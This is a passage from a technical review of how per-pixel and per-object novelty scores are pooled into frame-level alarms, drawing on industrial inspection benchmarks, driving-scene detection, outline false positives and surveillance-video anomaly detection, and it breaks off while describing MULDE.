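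The scores also differ in scale: normalised entropy cannot exceed 1, but a Mahalanobis score has no upper limit. An upper limit restricts $k$ for a small object through the earlier condition for the top-k mean, $k<a(h-b)/(m-b)$. If the background scores 0.05 and ordinary boundaries score 0.8, $k$ can be at most 1.27 times the object's area, even when every pixel of the object scores the maximum of 1. With an unbounded score, an object can score far above the ordinary clusters, which allows a much larger $k$.

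An unbounded score also lets a single faulty pixel dominate a frame. The supplement to *Better than Average* warns that extreme values could have this effect and that such scores may need pooling rules designed for them. A patch maximum that performs poorly on entropy maps could therefore work well on Mahalanobis maps, while a plain mean could become less stable.

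## Benchmark comparisons on industrial inspection images

Researchers in factory inspection have compared pooling rules on unbounded, distance-based scores. Their systems train only on photographs of flawless products, and most calculate a score map first and pool it in a separate last step. The pooling rule can therefore change while the map stays fixed, so any difference in AUROC must come from the rule. *Better than Average* also reuses its score maps, but many of its novel images differ from the ordinary ones throughout the image. In inspection photographs, the same camera captures defective and flawless screws, which differ mainly in the defect.

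Most comparisons use two benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA. MVTec AD has 5,354 images of 15 products and materials, such as bottles, pills and carpet. VisA covers 12 products, and some of its images show several objects. *AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz et al., 2025) notes that only 2.74% of pixels in MVTec AD and 0.55% in VisA are defective. VisA therefore better represents a small obstacle, although the average obstacle in SegmentMeIfYouCan is even smaller.

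### PaDiM and PatchCore

Two older systems, PaDiM and PatchCore, use the maximum patch score as the score for the whole image. PaDiM compares each image patch with patches at the same position in the training images. It fits a mean and a covariance matrix to the training features at that position and uses the Mahalanobis distance as the novelty score. Each mean describes a position rather than a class, so the method works best if every product lies in the same place.

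PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2022) present in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, depends less on alignment. It stores patch features from all positions in a memory bank $M$ and scores a new patch $z_i$ by its distance to the nearest stored one:

$$s_i=\min_{m\in M}\lVert z_i-m\rVert$$

The bank keeps only a small share of the training patches, for example 1%. Patches are added one at a time, each as far as possible from those already in the bank.

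The image score is essentially the highest patch score, because one anomalous patch is enough to make an image anomalous. Roth and colleagues multiply this maximum by a factor that is larger when the nearest stored patch is itself isolated, and they found the result more robust than the plain maximum. But the corrected score still ignores the other patch scores in the map.

### What StructCore adds to the maximum

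StructCore, the method of Chae and colleagues, keeps the maximum and adds a term for how unusual the whole map is:

$$f=\max_i s_i+\lambda D,\qquad D=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(\frac{\phi_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

The three values $\phi_j$ are the map's spread (the standard deviation of all its scores), its top-1% mean and its roughness (the average difference between neighbouring scores). Each has a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over the flawless training images. If a map is 2 standard deviations above normal in spread, 3 in top-1% mean and 1 in roughness, $D$ is $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.74. The weight $\lambda$ makes both terms vary equally among flawless images. The paper also mentions a fixed weight of 0.05, but the average AUROC hardly changes for weights between 0.05 and 0.20.

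Like the learned combination in *Better than Average*, StructCore also counts unusually low values as novel, so it is not monotonic. Raising unusually low scores in a map towards normal reduces $D$, and the image score falls unless the maximum rises enough to compensate.

The next table gives the average AUROC in percent on MVTec AD. Every row includes the maximum and uses the same kind of score map, made by comparing patch features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network.

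| Added to the maximum | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.68 |
| Roughness | 99.07 |
| Spread | 99.57 |
| Top-1% mean | 99.57 |
| Spread and top-1% mean | 99.66 |
| All three | 99.67 |

The top-1% mean alone provides nine tenths of the improvement. Roughness is the only one of the three values that depends on where the scores lie, and including it with the other two improves the result by just 0.01 points. With features from an older network, the full method improves on the maximum by only 0.3 points, from 98.9% to 99.2%.

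Most products leave little room for improvement, since the maximum alone exceeds 99% in 11 of the 15 categories. Pills, screws, capsules and cables account for almost nine tenths of the total gain.

### Evidence in a single peak

Chae and colleagues also tested $D$ without the maximum. The table compares memory banks that keep 1% and 10% of the training patches. Macaroni2 is one of VisA's categories.

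| Image score | MVTec AD, 1% | MVTec AD, 10% | VisA, 1% | VisA, 10% | Macaroni2, 1% | Macaroni2, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum alone | 98.7 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| $D$ alone | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 90.4 | 86.4 |
| Both | 99.6 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 94.2 | 93.1 |

On MVTec AD, $D$ is sufficient on its own. On VisA with the smaller bank, $D$ and the maximum do about equally well on average but fail on different products. For cashews, $D$ reaches 98.1% and the maximum 94.2%, while for macaroni2 the maximum is 3.9 points better. With the larger bank, the maximum's lead on macaroni2 grows to 8.3 points, and combining the two improves on the maximum alone by only 0.1 points across VisA.

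The paper does not explain the result for macaroni2, but a likely reason is that the evidence lies in very few patches. The map has 28 by 28 patches, so its top 1% is about seven of them. If a defect fills one patch, the maximum keeps all of its excess score, but only about a seventh reaches the top-1% mean and at most a twenty-eighth reaches the spread. The same would happen with a distant crate, so an alarm that must detect one should keep some term that responds to a single peak.

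Chae and colleagues attribute the maximum's failures mainly to defects that are subtle or spread over a large area. This explanation does not fit the pills and screws, which gain the most from the extra term, because Zhou and colleagues show examples of both with defects of only a few pixels.

Another probable cause is that, with the smaller memory bank, some flawless pills had stray peaks where no stored patch was similar enough. The larger bank raises the maximum's AUROC on pills from 93.7% to 99.4%, slightly above the combined score's 99.2%, although the defects are the same. If the larger bank includes the smaller one, the extra patches can only lower the scores, by bringing the nearest matches closer. The improvement must then come from flawless pills whose highest scores fell further than those of defective ones.

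The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper reports two results for the maximum on pills, 93.7% and, in its comparison of the three terms, 98.1%. Its two results for cables also differ, by 5 points. The larger bank does not improve the maximum's result on cables and barely improves it on screws, so stray peaks from missing references can't explain every failure. The paper's own explanation may be right for cables.

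The larger bank may also make $D$ less reliable, because the stored patches and the normal values $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ come from the same flawless images. Storing more patches from these images makes the images' own scores unusually low, so new flawless images may look abnormal in comparison. Calibrating on separate images would avoid this.

### Stray peaks in ordinary images

Damm and colleagues' method uses as few as one flawless reference image, so incomplete reference data is a particular problem for it. They score each patch by its cosine distance to the nearest reference patch, then average the highest 1% of these distances to score the image, partly to limit the effect of a single high distance. With 200 to 1,000 patches per image, the average covers 2 to 10 distances.

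The supplement to *AnomalyDINO* tests this choice on fixed score maps. On MVTec AD with one reference image, the top-1% mean reaches 96.5% and the maximum reaches 95.0%. With eight reference images, they reach 98.0% and 97.2%. The advantage of the top-1% mean therefore falls from 1.5 to 0.8 points as the references cover more of the normal variation, much as the larger memory bank helped the maximum on pills. Each result is an average of three runs with different reference images, with standard deviations of up to 1 point.

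A stray peak can arise when the only reference image shows a capsule turned so that its printed text is hidden. The text on a flawless capsule then has no match and scores high. Dirt in the background has the same effect. In one VisA image, the method gave a defective product a high score because of specks in the background, not the defect. This counts as a success in image-level AUROC, so a good result does not prove that the highest score lies on the defect.

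Other researchers had already avoided the maximum for this reason. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Multi-level Structures for Anomaly Detection*, considered it the intuitive choice but averaged their patch scores, because slight corruption of a normal image could otherwise cause a false alarm. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *UniFormaly*, object to judging a whole image by one patch. When they sorted defects into types, features from the highest-scoring patch gave an agreement of 0.38 with the true types, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging the features of the top 1% of patches raised it to 0.50. Stray peaks may explain part of this difference, but averaging also makes features less noisy.

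One answer to these objections is to remove the stray peaks before pooling. Damm and colleagues mask out the background, which considerably improves detection in many categories. Lee, Lim and colleagues do the same with a mask taken from the network's attention, a map of the regions that most influence its output. Their AUROC on MVTec AD is 93.0% with a rough mask, and smoothing the mask raises it to 99.3% without changing the pooling rule. That gain is much larger than most differences between the maximum and a top-k mean. On the road, however, such a mask could also remove the obstacle.

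Zhou and colleagues calculate three maps, at different scales, of how probable each region is under the training data. They multiply the maps instead of adding them, which suppresses noise that appears in only one map and raises the AUROC from 99.4% to 99.7%.

In *AnomalyDINO*, blurring the map before taking its maximum did not help, giving 94.9% with one reference image compared with 95.0% without blurring. But the blur had a standard deviation of 4 pixels and each patch was 14 pixels wide, so it averaged little beyond a single patch. The result is weak evidence about taking the maximum after smoothing over a window several patches wide.

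Damm and colleagues recommend a rule that responds to the highest distances, such as the maximum, if a defect may affect only one patch. If defects cover larger areas, they recommend a high percentile of the distances.

### From the top few percent to the mean

Zhou and colleagues varied $k$ from a single pixel to the whole map on MVTec AD. The top-3% mean gave the best AUROC, 99.7%, and AUROC stayed above 99.2% for every tested share from 1% to 10%. Averaging the whole map reduced it to 86.5%.

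That drop is surprising because CS-Flow, an earlier system of the same type, reaches 98.7% with the plain mean. Zhou and colleagues explain that their maps locate defects precisely, so only the defective region scores high and a small defect barely raises the average. CS-Flow was not designed to locate defects, and its high scores may extend over larger areas. The mean can therefore perform worse on a more precise score map.

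The maximum and the top-3% mean both separate defective from flawless bottles perfectly, but the top-3% mean leaves a wider gap between the two groups' scores. This wider gap, which the AUROC does not measure, makes it easier to set a threshold that still works when conditions change slightly.

The best $k$ depends on the kind of novelty the system should find, as well as on the object's size. Lee, Lim and colleagues tested averaging the highest 0.1% to 20% of patch scores, both on factory defects and on photographs whose main subject belongs to an unfamiliar class. At 0.1%, which they treat as equivalent to using only the highest score, detection of unfamiliar classes was much weaker than detection of defects. The gap narrowed with larger shares, and about 5% worked well for both. A scratch may fill only one patch, but an unfamiliar animal fills many, so averaging more scores adds evidence.

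Top-k means are now common in this field. *Dinomaly* (2025) averages the top 1% of pixels, and *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses AnomalyDINO's top-1% mean. In the comparison by Chae and colleagues, Dinomaly and StructCore both score 99.6% on MVTec AD, while on VisA Dinomaly scores 98.7% and StructCore 98.4%. The two systems use different score maps, so these results do not show which pooling rule is better, but they do show that a simple top-1% mean can compete with StructCore's more complicated formula if the map is good.

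### From factory images to roads

Differences of a few tenths of a point near 99% AUROC are weak evidence for choosing a road alarm. The full StructCore formula raises the average AUROC from 98.68% to 99.67%, which removes three quarters of the wrongly ordered pairs. But the MVTec AD test set has only 115 images per category on average, including the defective ones. If each category had 30 flawless test images, one flawless image that outscored every defective one would lower that category's AUROC by 3.3 points. Correcting four or five such images across all 15 categories would then account for the whole average gain.

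These benchmarks are also too small to check a low false-alarm rate. MVTec AD has between 60 and 391 training images per category, while Reehorst and Schniter's method needs 230 calibration images for a 1% rate.

The mean's drop in performance is far larger than these uncertainties, and its cause also applies to small obstacles on roads. The choice between the maximum and a top-k mean is less likely to carry over, because it depends on how often ordinary images have stray peaks. These should be more common on the road, because training drives cannot cover every unusual but harmless cyclist, whereas a factory can photograph the same product until its reference images cover nearly all normal variation. Some stray peaks on the road will also span entire objects, which a top-k mean with a small k cannot average away.

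Factory cameras are fixed, so a given defect covers about the same number of pixels in each image, which makes $k$ easier to choose than on a road. PaDiM's separate mean for each position would help little in traffic, because a patch that shows asphalt in one frame may show a lorry in the next.

Each category always shows the same product, so these tests cannot measure how crowding affects the maximum. StructCore could also have a problem in traffic, since a busy but harmless street may have a more varied and rougher score map than a quiet one. This would register as novelty in $D$ unless the calibration frames included enough busy streets. Including them would increase $\sigma_j$ and make $D$ less sensitive everywhere.

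Variety in the training data may be less of a problem. When Lee, Lim and colleagues put all 15 MVTec AD products into one memory bank, the AUROC fell only from 99.3% to 99.2%. But each test image still showed a single product.

Patch scores also miss familiar parts in the wrong arrangement. One defect in MVTec AD is a cable with two blue wires where there should be three wires of different colours. Every patch has a close match in the reference image, so *AnomalyDINO* has an AUROC of 50.2% on this defect, no better than chance. A familiar car standing across a motorway lane could cause the same failure under any pooling rule.

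The test closest to traffic in this literature uses surveillance videos of pedestrians from 12 scenes, in which fighting or cycling counts as abnormal. Roth et al. and Zhou et al. both use these videos only to measure how well the score maps locate the abnormal behaviour, which does not involve pooling.

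## Measurements of why ordinary crowded scenes score high

The false-alarm formula for the maximum score, $1-(1-a)^n$, uses the same error rate $a$ for every known object. Measurements on driving images show that some kinds of ordinary objects and pixels score above the same threshold far more often than others. A frame's false-alarm rate therefore depends on which kinds it contains as well as how many objects and pixels there are.

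### Box size and contact with the image border

The most detailed measurements for objects come from Lee, Park and Kang. They call their novelty score PLUM, for "pooled, leveled, unit-norm Mahalanobis". It works on a finished detector without retraining, in five steps:

1. Average the backbone features inside the box and scale the resulting vector to unit length.
2. Calculate the Mahalanobis score relative to the nearest class mean. An estimated covariance matrix for 2,048 features is unstable, so the method blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix.
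3. Assign the box to one of eight groups. There are four size levels, with limits at 112, 224 and 448 pixels for the square root of the box area, and each level has separate groups for boxes that touch the image border and boxes that do not.
4. Remove the remaining effect of size. For a score $s$ and a box area $A$, the corrected score is $s-\theta_g-\eta_g\log A$, where $\theta_g$ and $\eta_g$ describe a straight line fitted to known boxes in group $g$.
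5. Rank the corrected score among known reference boxes of the same group, which gives a conformal p-value.

Half of the training images provide the class means and the covariance, a quarter provide the lines, and the last quarter provide the reference boxes. On BDD100K, the procedure reaches an AUROC of 96.3% with features from the detector's backbone, but at most 88.2% with features from its final layers. The final layers learn only to tell the known classes apart, so they can lose the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar object.

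Lee, Park and Kang tested which known boxes score high by setting a threshold meant to flag 5% of them and counting the flags in each group. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of boxes flagged in any group, for BDD100K and for PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. FPR95 here is the share of novel objects missed. Both FPR95 and AUROC are averages over novel objects from MS-COCO and OpenImages, another photo collection.

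| Reference boxes | BDD100K: group rates | AUROC | FPR95 | PASCAL-VOC: group rates | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known boxes | 0.0–36.6 | 94.4 | 38.8 | 0.05–20.1 | 74.2 | 80.2 |
| Same size level | 3.4–36.2 | 96.2 | 19.3 | 2.5–6.3 | 91.8 | 40.7 |
| Same size level and border contact | 2.6–5.3 | 95.9 | 22.0 | 0.8–7.4 | 91.8 | 41.1 |
| Same, after removing the size trend | 2.6–5.8 | 96.3 | 19.1 | 0.8–7.5 | 93.0 | 36.7 |

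With one threshold for all boxes, the excess false alarms fall on small boxes and on boxes at the image border. On BDD100K, grouping boxes by size alone is not enough, because small boxes at the border still score much higher than other small boxes. A car that the border cuts in half has different features from a whole car.

Grouping also halves the share of missed novel objects on BDD100K. Lee, Park and Kang explain this with an invented example in which known small boxes have an average distance of 10, known large boxes have an average of 0, and novel objects of either size average 2 more than known ones. All distances have a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold of 11.28 for both sizes flags 5% of the known boxes overall, but it flags 10% of the small known boxes and almost no large box, novel or not. Comparing boxes only with others of their size raises the AUROC in this example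 from 71% to 92%. Taking the maximum over uncorrected distances would have the same fault because a large novel object at about 2 would almost never outscore an ordinary small one at about 10.

Other scores are also uneven across groups. Lee, Park and Kang tested eight of them on BDD100K, setting each threshold to flag 5% of all known boxes. The share of known boxes flagged in the worst group ranged from 13.5% to 66.8%. Four of the eight scores flagged a larger share than the ungrouped distance, which flagged 36.6%. A score based on the detector's highest class probability flagged 46.0%.

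### Consequences for a maximum over the frame

Lee, Park and Kang do not pool their scores, so the effect on a frame alarm has to be inferred. The next table is calculated for independent boxes, which their guarantee also assumes, and for an alarm that sounds if any box is flagged. With a shared threshold, the error rate is 36.6% for small boxes at the border, 5% for other small boxes and 0% for large boxes. With ranking within groups, it is 5% for every box.

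| Known objects in the frame | Common threshold | Ranked within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 small boxes away from the border | 64% | 64% |
| 16 small boxes away from the border, 4 at the border | 93% | 64% |
| 5 large boxes | 0% | 23% |

Ranking within groups removes the extra false alarms from cut-off objects but adds some in frames with large objects. It does not reduce false alarms from a crowd of small figures in the middle of the frame. Small boxes away from the border make up 87% of the known boxes on BDD100K, so an overall false-alarm rate of 5% already limits theirs to about 5.7%. Lee, Park and Kang say that PLUM spreads false alarms evenly over the kinds of box and does not remove them. Taking the maximum score over the boxes in a frame still requires a correction for the number of boxes, which PLUM does not include.

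Combining PLUM with such a correction requires more reference boxes. Each group now needs its own 1,999 reference scores for a 1% false-alarm rate with 20 objects, and only two of the eight BDD100K groups have that many. The group of the largest boxes away from the border has 68, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/69, or 1.4%. An object in this group, such as an overturned lorry that fills half the frame, could not trigger the alarm, however unfamiliar it looked. The references come from about 2,500 images, and collecting 1,999 boxes for this group at the same rate would take about 73,000 images.

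A simpler correction would divide each group's size-corrected scores by their standard deviation. Unlike a rank, the result has no limit, so an extreme score from a rare group could still determine the maximum. But the guarantee would be lost, because groups with the same standard deviation can still differ in how often extreme scores occur.

Correcting for border contact can also remove useful evidence. With another detector, Deformable DETR, the correction helped narrow the group rates on BDD100K from 2.0–19.7% to 2.6–6.3%, but the AUROC fell from 95.8% to 94.4%. About a third of the novel objects in this test touch the border, compared with 2.7% of the known ones, which favors a score that is high for any box touching the border. This advantage probably comes from the photo collections, where the subject often fills the picture. Lost cargo ahead of a vehicle first appears small and away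 from the border, so the lower AUROC may matter little on the road.

All these results apply to boxes that the detector kept because its confidence was high enough. *NEST* (2026), a study of detecting unknown objects in everyday photographs, suggests that pooling every candidate box would be worse. Its detector estimates the probability that a box contains none of the known classes. The median is 0.84 for ordinary background and only 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because an unknown object often resembles a known class. When the detector keeps the 100 highest-ranked detections per image, most of them are background and only 0.52% of the unknown objects remain, so a maximum over such candidates would mostly select background.

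### Hidden and distant objects

In a crowd, people and vehicles hide parts of other objects, much as the image border does. PLUM does not group boxes by occlusion, so the evidence on occlusion comes from other kinds of score.

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, trained a detector to predict how far each side of a box might be from its correct position. On the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K, this uncertainty, relative to box size, is higher for objects that look smaller. When traffic lights and signs are excluded, it is 34% lower for visible objects than for occluded ones. Traffic lights and signs obscure this pattern because they are rarely occluded but have about twice the uncertainty of other classes.

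Uncertainty about a box's position is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the image and would remain even with more training data. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, is closer to what a novelty score should measure. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (Kraus and Dietmayer, 2019) measured both for pedestrians in European cities. The correlation between occlusion and the predicted variance of the box width reached 0.50, but epistemic uncertainty showed no correlation with occlusion. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018), which detected vehicles with a laser scanner, aleatoric uncertainty rose with distance, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.57, while epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

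These results do not establish whether half-hidden known objects have high Mahalanobis scores. PLUM's border boxes suggest that they do, since those boxes also show incomplete objects. None of these studies measures how an object's score varies with the number of objects around it, so whether crowding itself raises each score remains untested.

Kraus and Dietmayer's detector starts from nine template box sizes, and they report that uncertainties from different templates are not on the same scale. An occluded pedestrian detected with one template can have a lower uncertainty than a fully visible one detected with another. If the uncertainties were pooled by taking the maximum over all boxes, the result would depend partly on which template produced each box.

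A system that could recognise occlusion could treat it as PLUM treats border contact. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) estimates occlusion from a single camera by comparing two cues to a pedestrian's distance. On KITTI, its estimate separates heavily occluded from fully visible pedestrians with an AUROC of 90.9%, and it works about equally well within narrow distance bands. But the detector misses 27% of largely occluded pedestrians, compared with 3% of visible ones. Missed pedestrians have no box and therefore no object score, so measurements on detected boxes may understate the effect of occlusion.

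### Outlines in score maps

Pixel scores have no such gaps, but they are often high along the outlines of familiar things, as in all the example outputs of Angus and colleagues. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that an earlier method, RPL, produces many false positives along object boundaries and away from the road.

Laser-scanner data show the same pattern. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) reports higher epistemic uncertainty at boundaries and on pedestrians, vehicles, poles and vegetation than on roads and buildings. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) finds some uncertainty at class boundaries, in rare classes and at long range, even with a method that produces few false positives elsewhere.

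A busy crossing contains more of nearly everything on these lists than an empty road does. Natural scenery can also cause high scores. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows two older scores marking tree trunks in a forest as novel, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) mentions false positives in trees and sky.

Most of this evidence comes from looking at example maps, but *Anomaly Discovery in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation Comparison Networks* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2021) provides counts. It tests SynthCP, which rebuilds the image from the predicted labels and compares it with the original. At a threshold that catches 95% of novel pixels, SynthCP also flags 85.2% of misclassified known pixels, but only 23.0% of correctly classified ones. Misclassified pixels often lie near edges, such as the outline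 of a tree. The paper's own method, which compares the features of two networks without using predicted labels, reduces the 85.2% to 61.7%.

Even a very good network may remain uncertain about boundaries because their correct position is partly a matter of opinion. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares two people's labels for the same medical images. The labels differ on 5.3% of pixels, and 91.7% of the disagreement lies within two pixels of a boundary.

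Mixed features are another likely cause of high Mahalanobis scores. In the earlier two-feature example, cars average (4, 4) and pedestrians (12, 4). If the vector at a pedestrian's outline is an equal mixture of the two, it is (8, 4), which scores 10.67 relative to either mean. This is higher than object B's score of 8, even though cars and pedestrians are both familiar. Only about 0.5% of cars would score above 10.67. A box around a half-hidden pedestrian could have the same problem, because PLUM averages the features of everything inside the box.

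A rough calculation shows how outlines add up in a crowd. A pedestrian measuring 60 by 150 pixels has an outline of 420 pixels. If scores are high within two pixels on either side, each pedestrian adds about 1,680 high-scoring pixels. Forty such pedestrians add about 67,000, or 3.2% of a Cityscapes frame, if none overlap. That is 32 times the area of the average obstacle in SegmentMeIfYouCan. Thirteen pedestrians are enough to fill the highest-scoring 1% of the frame's pixels, and one is enough to fill the highest-scoring 0.05%.

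A single outline affects a large window less than a small one. A straight band 4 pixels wide fills a tenth of a 40 by 40 window, but two fifths of a 10 by 10 window. The advantage of a large window shrinks where many people overlap and several outlines cross the same window.

*Active Learning with Context Sampling and One-vs-Rest Entropy for Semantic Segmentation* (Wu, Marquez-Neila and colleagues, 2024) scores small image regions to decide which ones people should label. A few uncertain pixels at the edge of a region have little effect on its mean score but can give it a high maximum, so the method selects many background regions next to objects when it uses the maximum. This is useful for labelling because boundaries are hard to learn, but a novelty alarm that did the same would raise false alarms.

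### Correcting pixel scores before pooling

Pixel scores can also be corrected by comparing them with known examples of the same kind. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, did this by class. Their score starts from the max logit $L_i$, the highest class output at pixel $i$ before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. Typical values differ widely between classes, so they use the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the predicted class $c$ in the training images:

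$$S_i=\frac{L_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The novelty score is $-S_i$, where $S_i$ is the standardised max logit. Suppose that max logits have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 for road pixels, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 for train pixels. Before standardisation, a dog pixel that the network labels as road, with a max logit of 8, looks more familiar than an average train pixel, with a max logit of 6. After standardisation, the dog pixel's novelty score is 4 and the train pixel's is 0.

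Two more steps deal with outlines and noise. Boundary suppression takes the band of pixels within 8 pixels of a change in predicted class and replaces their scores with averages of nearby scores from outside the band. It repeats this four times, narrowing the band each time. A smoothing filter then averages each score with others up to 18 pixels away horizontally and vertically.

The next table gives results in percent for 100 road images with real obstacles. FPR95 here is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are novel.

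| Correction | AUROC | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| Standardisation by class | 96.5 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Standardisation and boundary suppression | 96.8 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| Standardisation and smoothing | 96.7 | 36.0 | 15.7 |
| All three | 96.9 | 36.6 | 14.5 |

Standardisation provides most of the reduction in false positives. Without it, the other steps raise the FPR95 of the max logit by 2.6 points, likely because those steps mix scores from neighbouring classes that have different scales, according to Jung and colleagues.

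The corrections also make a large difference on Cityscapes. Jung and colleagues treated every pixel above the same kind of threshold as an unexpected object and measured how well the remaining labels matched the correct ones. The standard overlap measure fell from 80.3%, with no pixels flagged, to 26.2% with the plain max logit and 68.7% with all three corrections. Still, an FPR95 of 14.5% would mean about 300,000 falsely flagged pixels in a frame at Cityscapes resolution, far too many for an alarm that a single pixel can trigger.

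Boundary suppression adds only 0.3 points of AUROC, and a similar filter tested by Angus and colleagues changed their results by about 0.001. Outlines cover a small share of the pixels, so their high scores have little effect on an AUROC calculated over all pixels. But a frame alarm based on the maximum or a small top-k mean depends on those few high scores, so removing them could lower the per-frame false-alarm rate much more than the small gain in AUROC would lead one to expect.

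The same corrections can hide a small obstacle. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing might erase obstacles as small as noise. Their filter samples points 6 pixels apart and gives the central one about 16% of the weight. An obstacle less than 6 pixels wide and high therefore keeps only about 16% of its excess score, while one of 46 by 46 pixels keeps its full score at the centre. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) widens the predicted road area by 10 pixels to suppress thin false positives along the edges of the road, and describes this width as a compromise between suppressing them and keeping small obstacles near the edge.

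Newer methods use the predicted classes in other ways. *Maskomaly* (2023) gives a fixed score wherever the regions of two known classes overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), which labels small cells of three-dimensional space, calculates scores differently for different classes and scales them all to between 0 and 1. *OoDDINO* (2025) sets separate thresholds for different image regions.

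*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) criticizes boundary suppression for needing tuning on each dataset. It instead sets the score to zero wherever the network confidently predicts a background class other than road, such as sky or vegetation. This removes many false positives, but it would also remove a roadside crate that the network confidently labels as vegetation, and no pooling rule could then recover it.

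## Experiments that pool the scores of detected objects in video and image selection

Lee, Park and Kang give each box a p-value but do not combine the p-values within a frame. Researchers who study surveillance video combine object scores into a frame score because their benchmarks label whole frames as normal or abnormal. The abnormal events are mostly behaviours, such as running, fighting or cycling in a pedestrian area. The object scores therefore often measure movement and posture instead of unfamiliar appearance, but the problem of pooling them is the same.

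### The maximum over people in surveillance video

In *Learning Regularity in Skeleton Trajectories for Anomaly Detection in Videos*, Morais, Le and colleagues (2019) reduce each person to a skeleton, a set of body-joint positions. They train a recurrent network on ordinary behaviour to reconstruct a person's recent movement and predict what comes next. A person's score is the average error over all short segments that include the current frame, and the frame score is the maximum over the people in view. They chose the maximum to suppress the influence of people behaving normally, whose number varies widely. If the frame score were an average, a runner's score would make up half of the weight when one walker was in view, but only a twentieth when there were nineteen.

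This argument covers missed detections but not false alarms, which become more likely with each additional pedestrian because any of them could receive a high score by mistake. Naji, Setkov and colleagues (2022), in *Spatio-temporal predictive tasks for abnormal event detection in videos*, use the maximum for a different reason, because they define a frame as abnormal if it contains at least one abnormal object. This definition would justify the maximum if object scores were free of error, but it does not determine the best pooling rule when scores are noisy.

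Reiss and Hoshen (2022), in *Attribute-based Representations for Accurate and Interpretable Video Anomaly Detection*, calculate three scores for each object:

- The velocity score uses optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between successive frames. It averages the motion inside the box in each of eight directions and measures how improbable the result is under a mixture of five Gaussians.
- The pose score is the distance from 17 body points to the most similar pose in the training videos.
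- The appearance score is the distance to the nearest training object in the features of CLIP, a large pretrained image network.

The frame score adds up three separate maxima:

$$f=\sum_{q}\max_{k}\frac{s_q(o_k)-\nu_q}{\mu_q-\nu_q}$$

Here $s_q(o_k)$ is the score of object $k$ for attribute $q$, and $\nu_q$ and $\mu_q$ are the lowest and highest scores of training objects. An object as unusual as the most unusual training object therefore gets a normalized score of 1. A filter then smooths the frame scores over time.

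In a crowd, the three maxima can come from three different people. Suppose three ordinary people each score 0.9 on a different attribute and 0.1 on the other two. Their frame scores 2.7, while a frame with one person who scores 0.8 on all three attributes scores only 2.4. Adding up each person's scores before taking the maximum would give 1.1 and 2.4, which correctly ranks the second frame higher.

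The scaling has a weakness too, because a single extreme training object sets $\mu_q$ and can shrink all other scores for that attribute. Reiss and Hoshen avoid one calibration error by excluding neighbours from the same video clip when they calculate the distances of training objects, since the same person appears almost unchanged in nearby frames.

The table gives frame-level AUROC in percent for two benchmarks, Avenue (one camera) and ShanghaiTech (13 cameras). All frames of a benchmark share one threshold.

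| Scores used | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Appearance | 85.4 | 72.5 |
| Velocity | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| Velocity and pose | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| All three | 93.3 | 85.1 |

Adding appearance features helps considerably on Avenue but hurts slightly on ShanghaiTech. Reiss and Hoshen suggest that irrelevant attributes often dominate these features. Each additional term also adds another maximum over everyone in the frame, which is another source of stray peaks.

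Calculating the AUROC for each video separately and then averaging raises the result for all three scores on ShanghaiTech from 85.1% to 89.6%. This in effect allows a different threshold for each video, so it hides differences between quiet and busy scenes. The lower figure is the one to use for a vehicle that has one threshold everywhere.

These experiments provide little direct evidence for taking the maximum, because all of them use it. Morais and colleagues test simpler versions of their network, and Reiss and Hoshen vary the features and the number of stored examples.

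*Track Any Anomalous Object* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a threshold to each object's score instead of calculating a score for the frame. Many of the flagged boxes are false positives because the scores of normal and abnormal objects overlap, so the system keeps only boxes that overlap with flagged boxes in enough neighbouring frames. This removes brief errors, but a harmless cyclist who looks odd for several seconds would still be flagged.

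### Scoring objects or the whole frame

Micorek, Possegger and colleagues (2024), in *MULDE*, apply the same kind of density model to individual objects and to whole frames. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a training feature vector $x$ and obtain a noisy copy $\tilde x$. Then they train a network $f$ so that its gradient matches the added noise:

$$\nabla f(\tilde x)\approx\frac{\tilde x-x}{\sigma^2}$$

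After training on many such pairs, $f$ approximates the negative log-density of the noisy features, up to a constant. MULDE evaluates $f$ at 16 noise levels and uses a Gaussian mixture to combine the 16 values into one novelty score.

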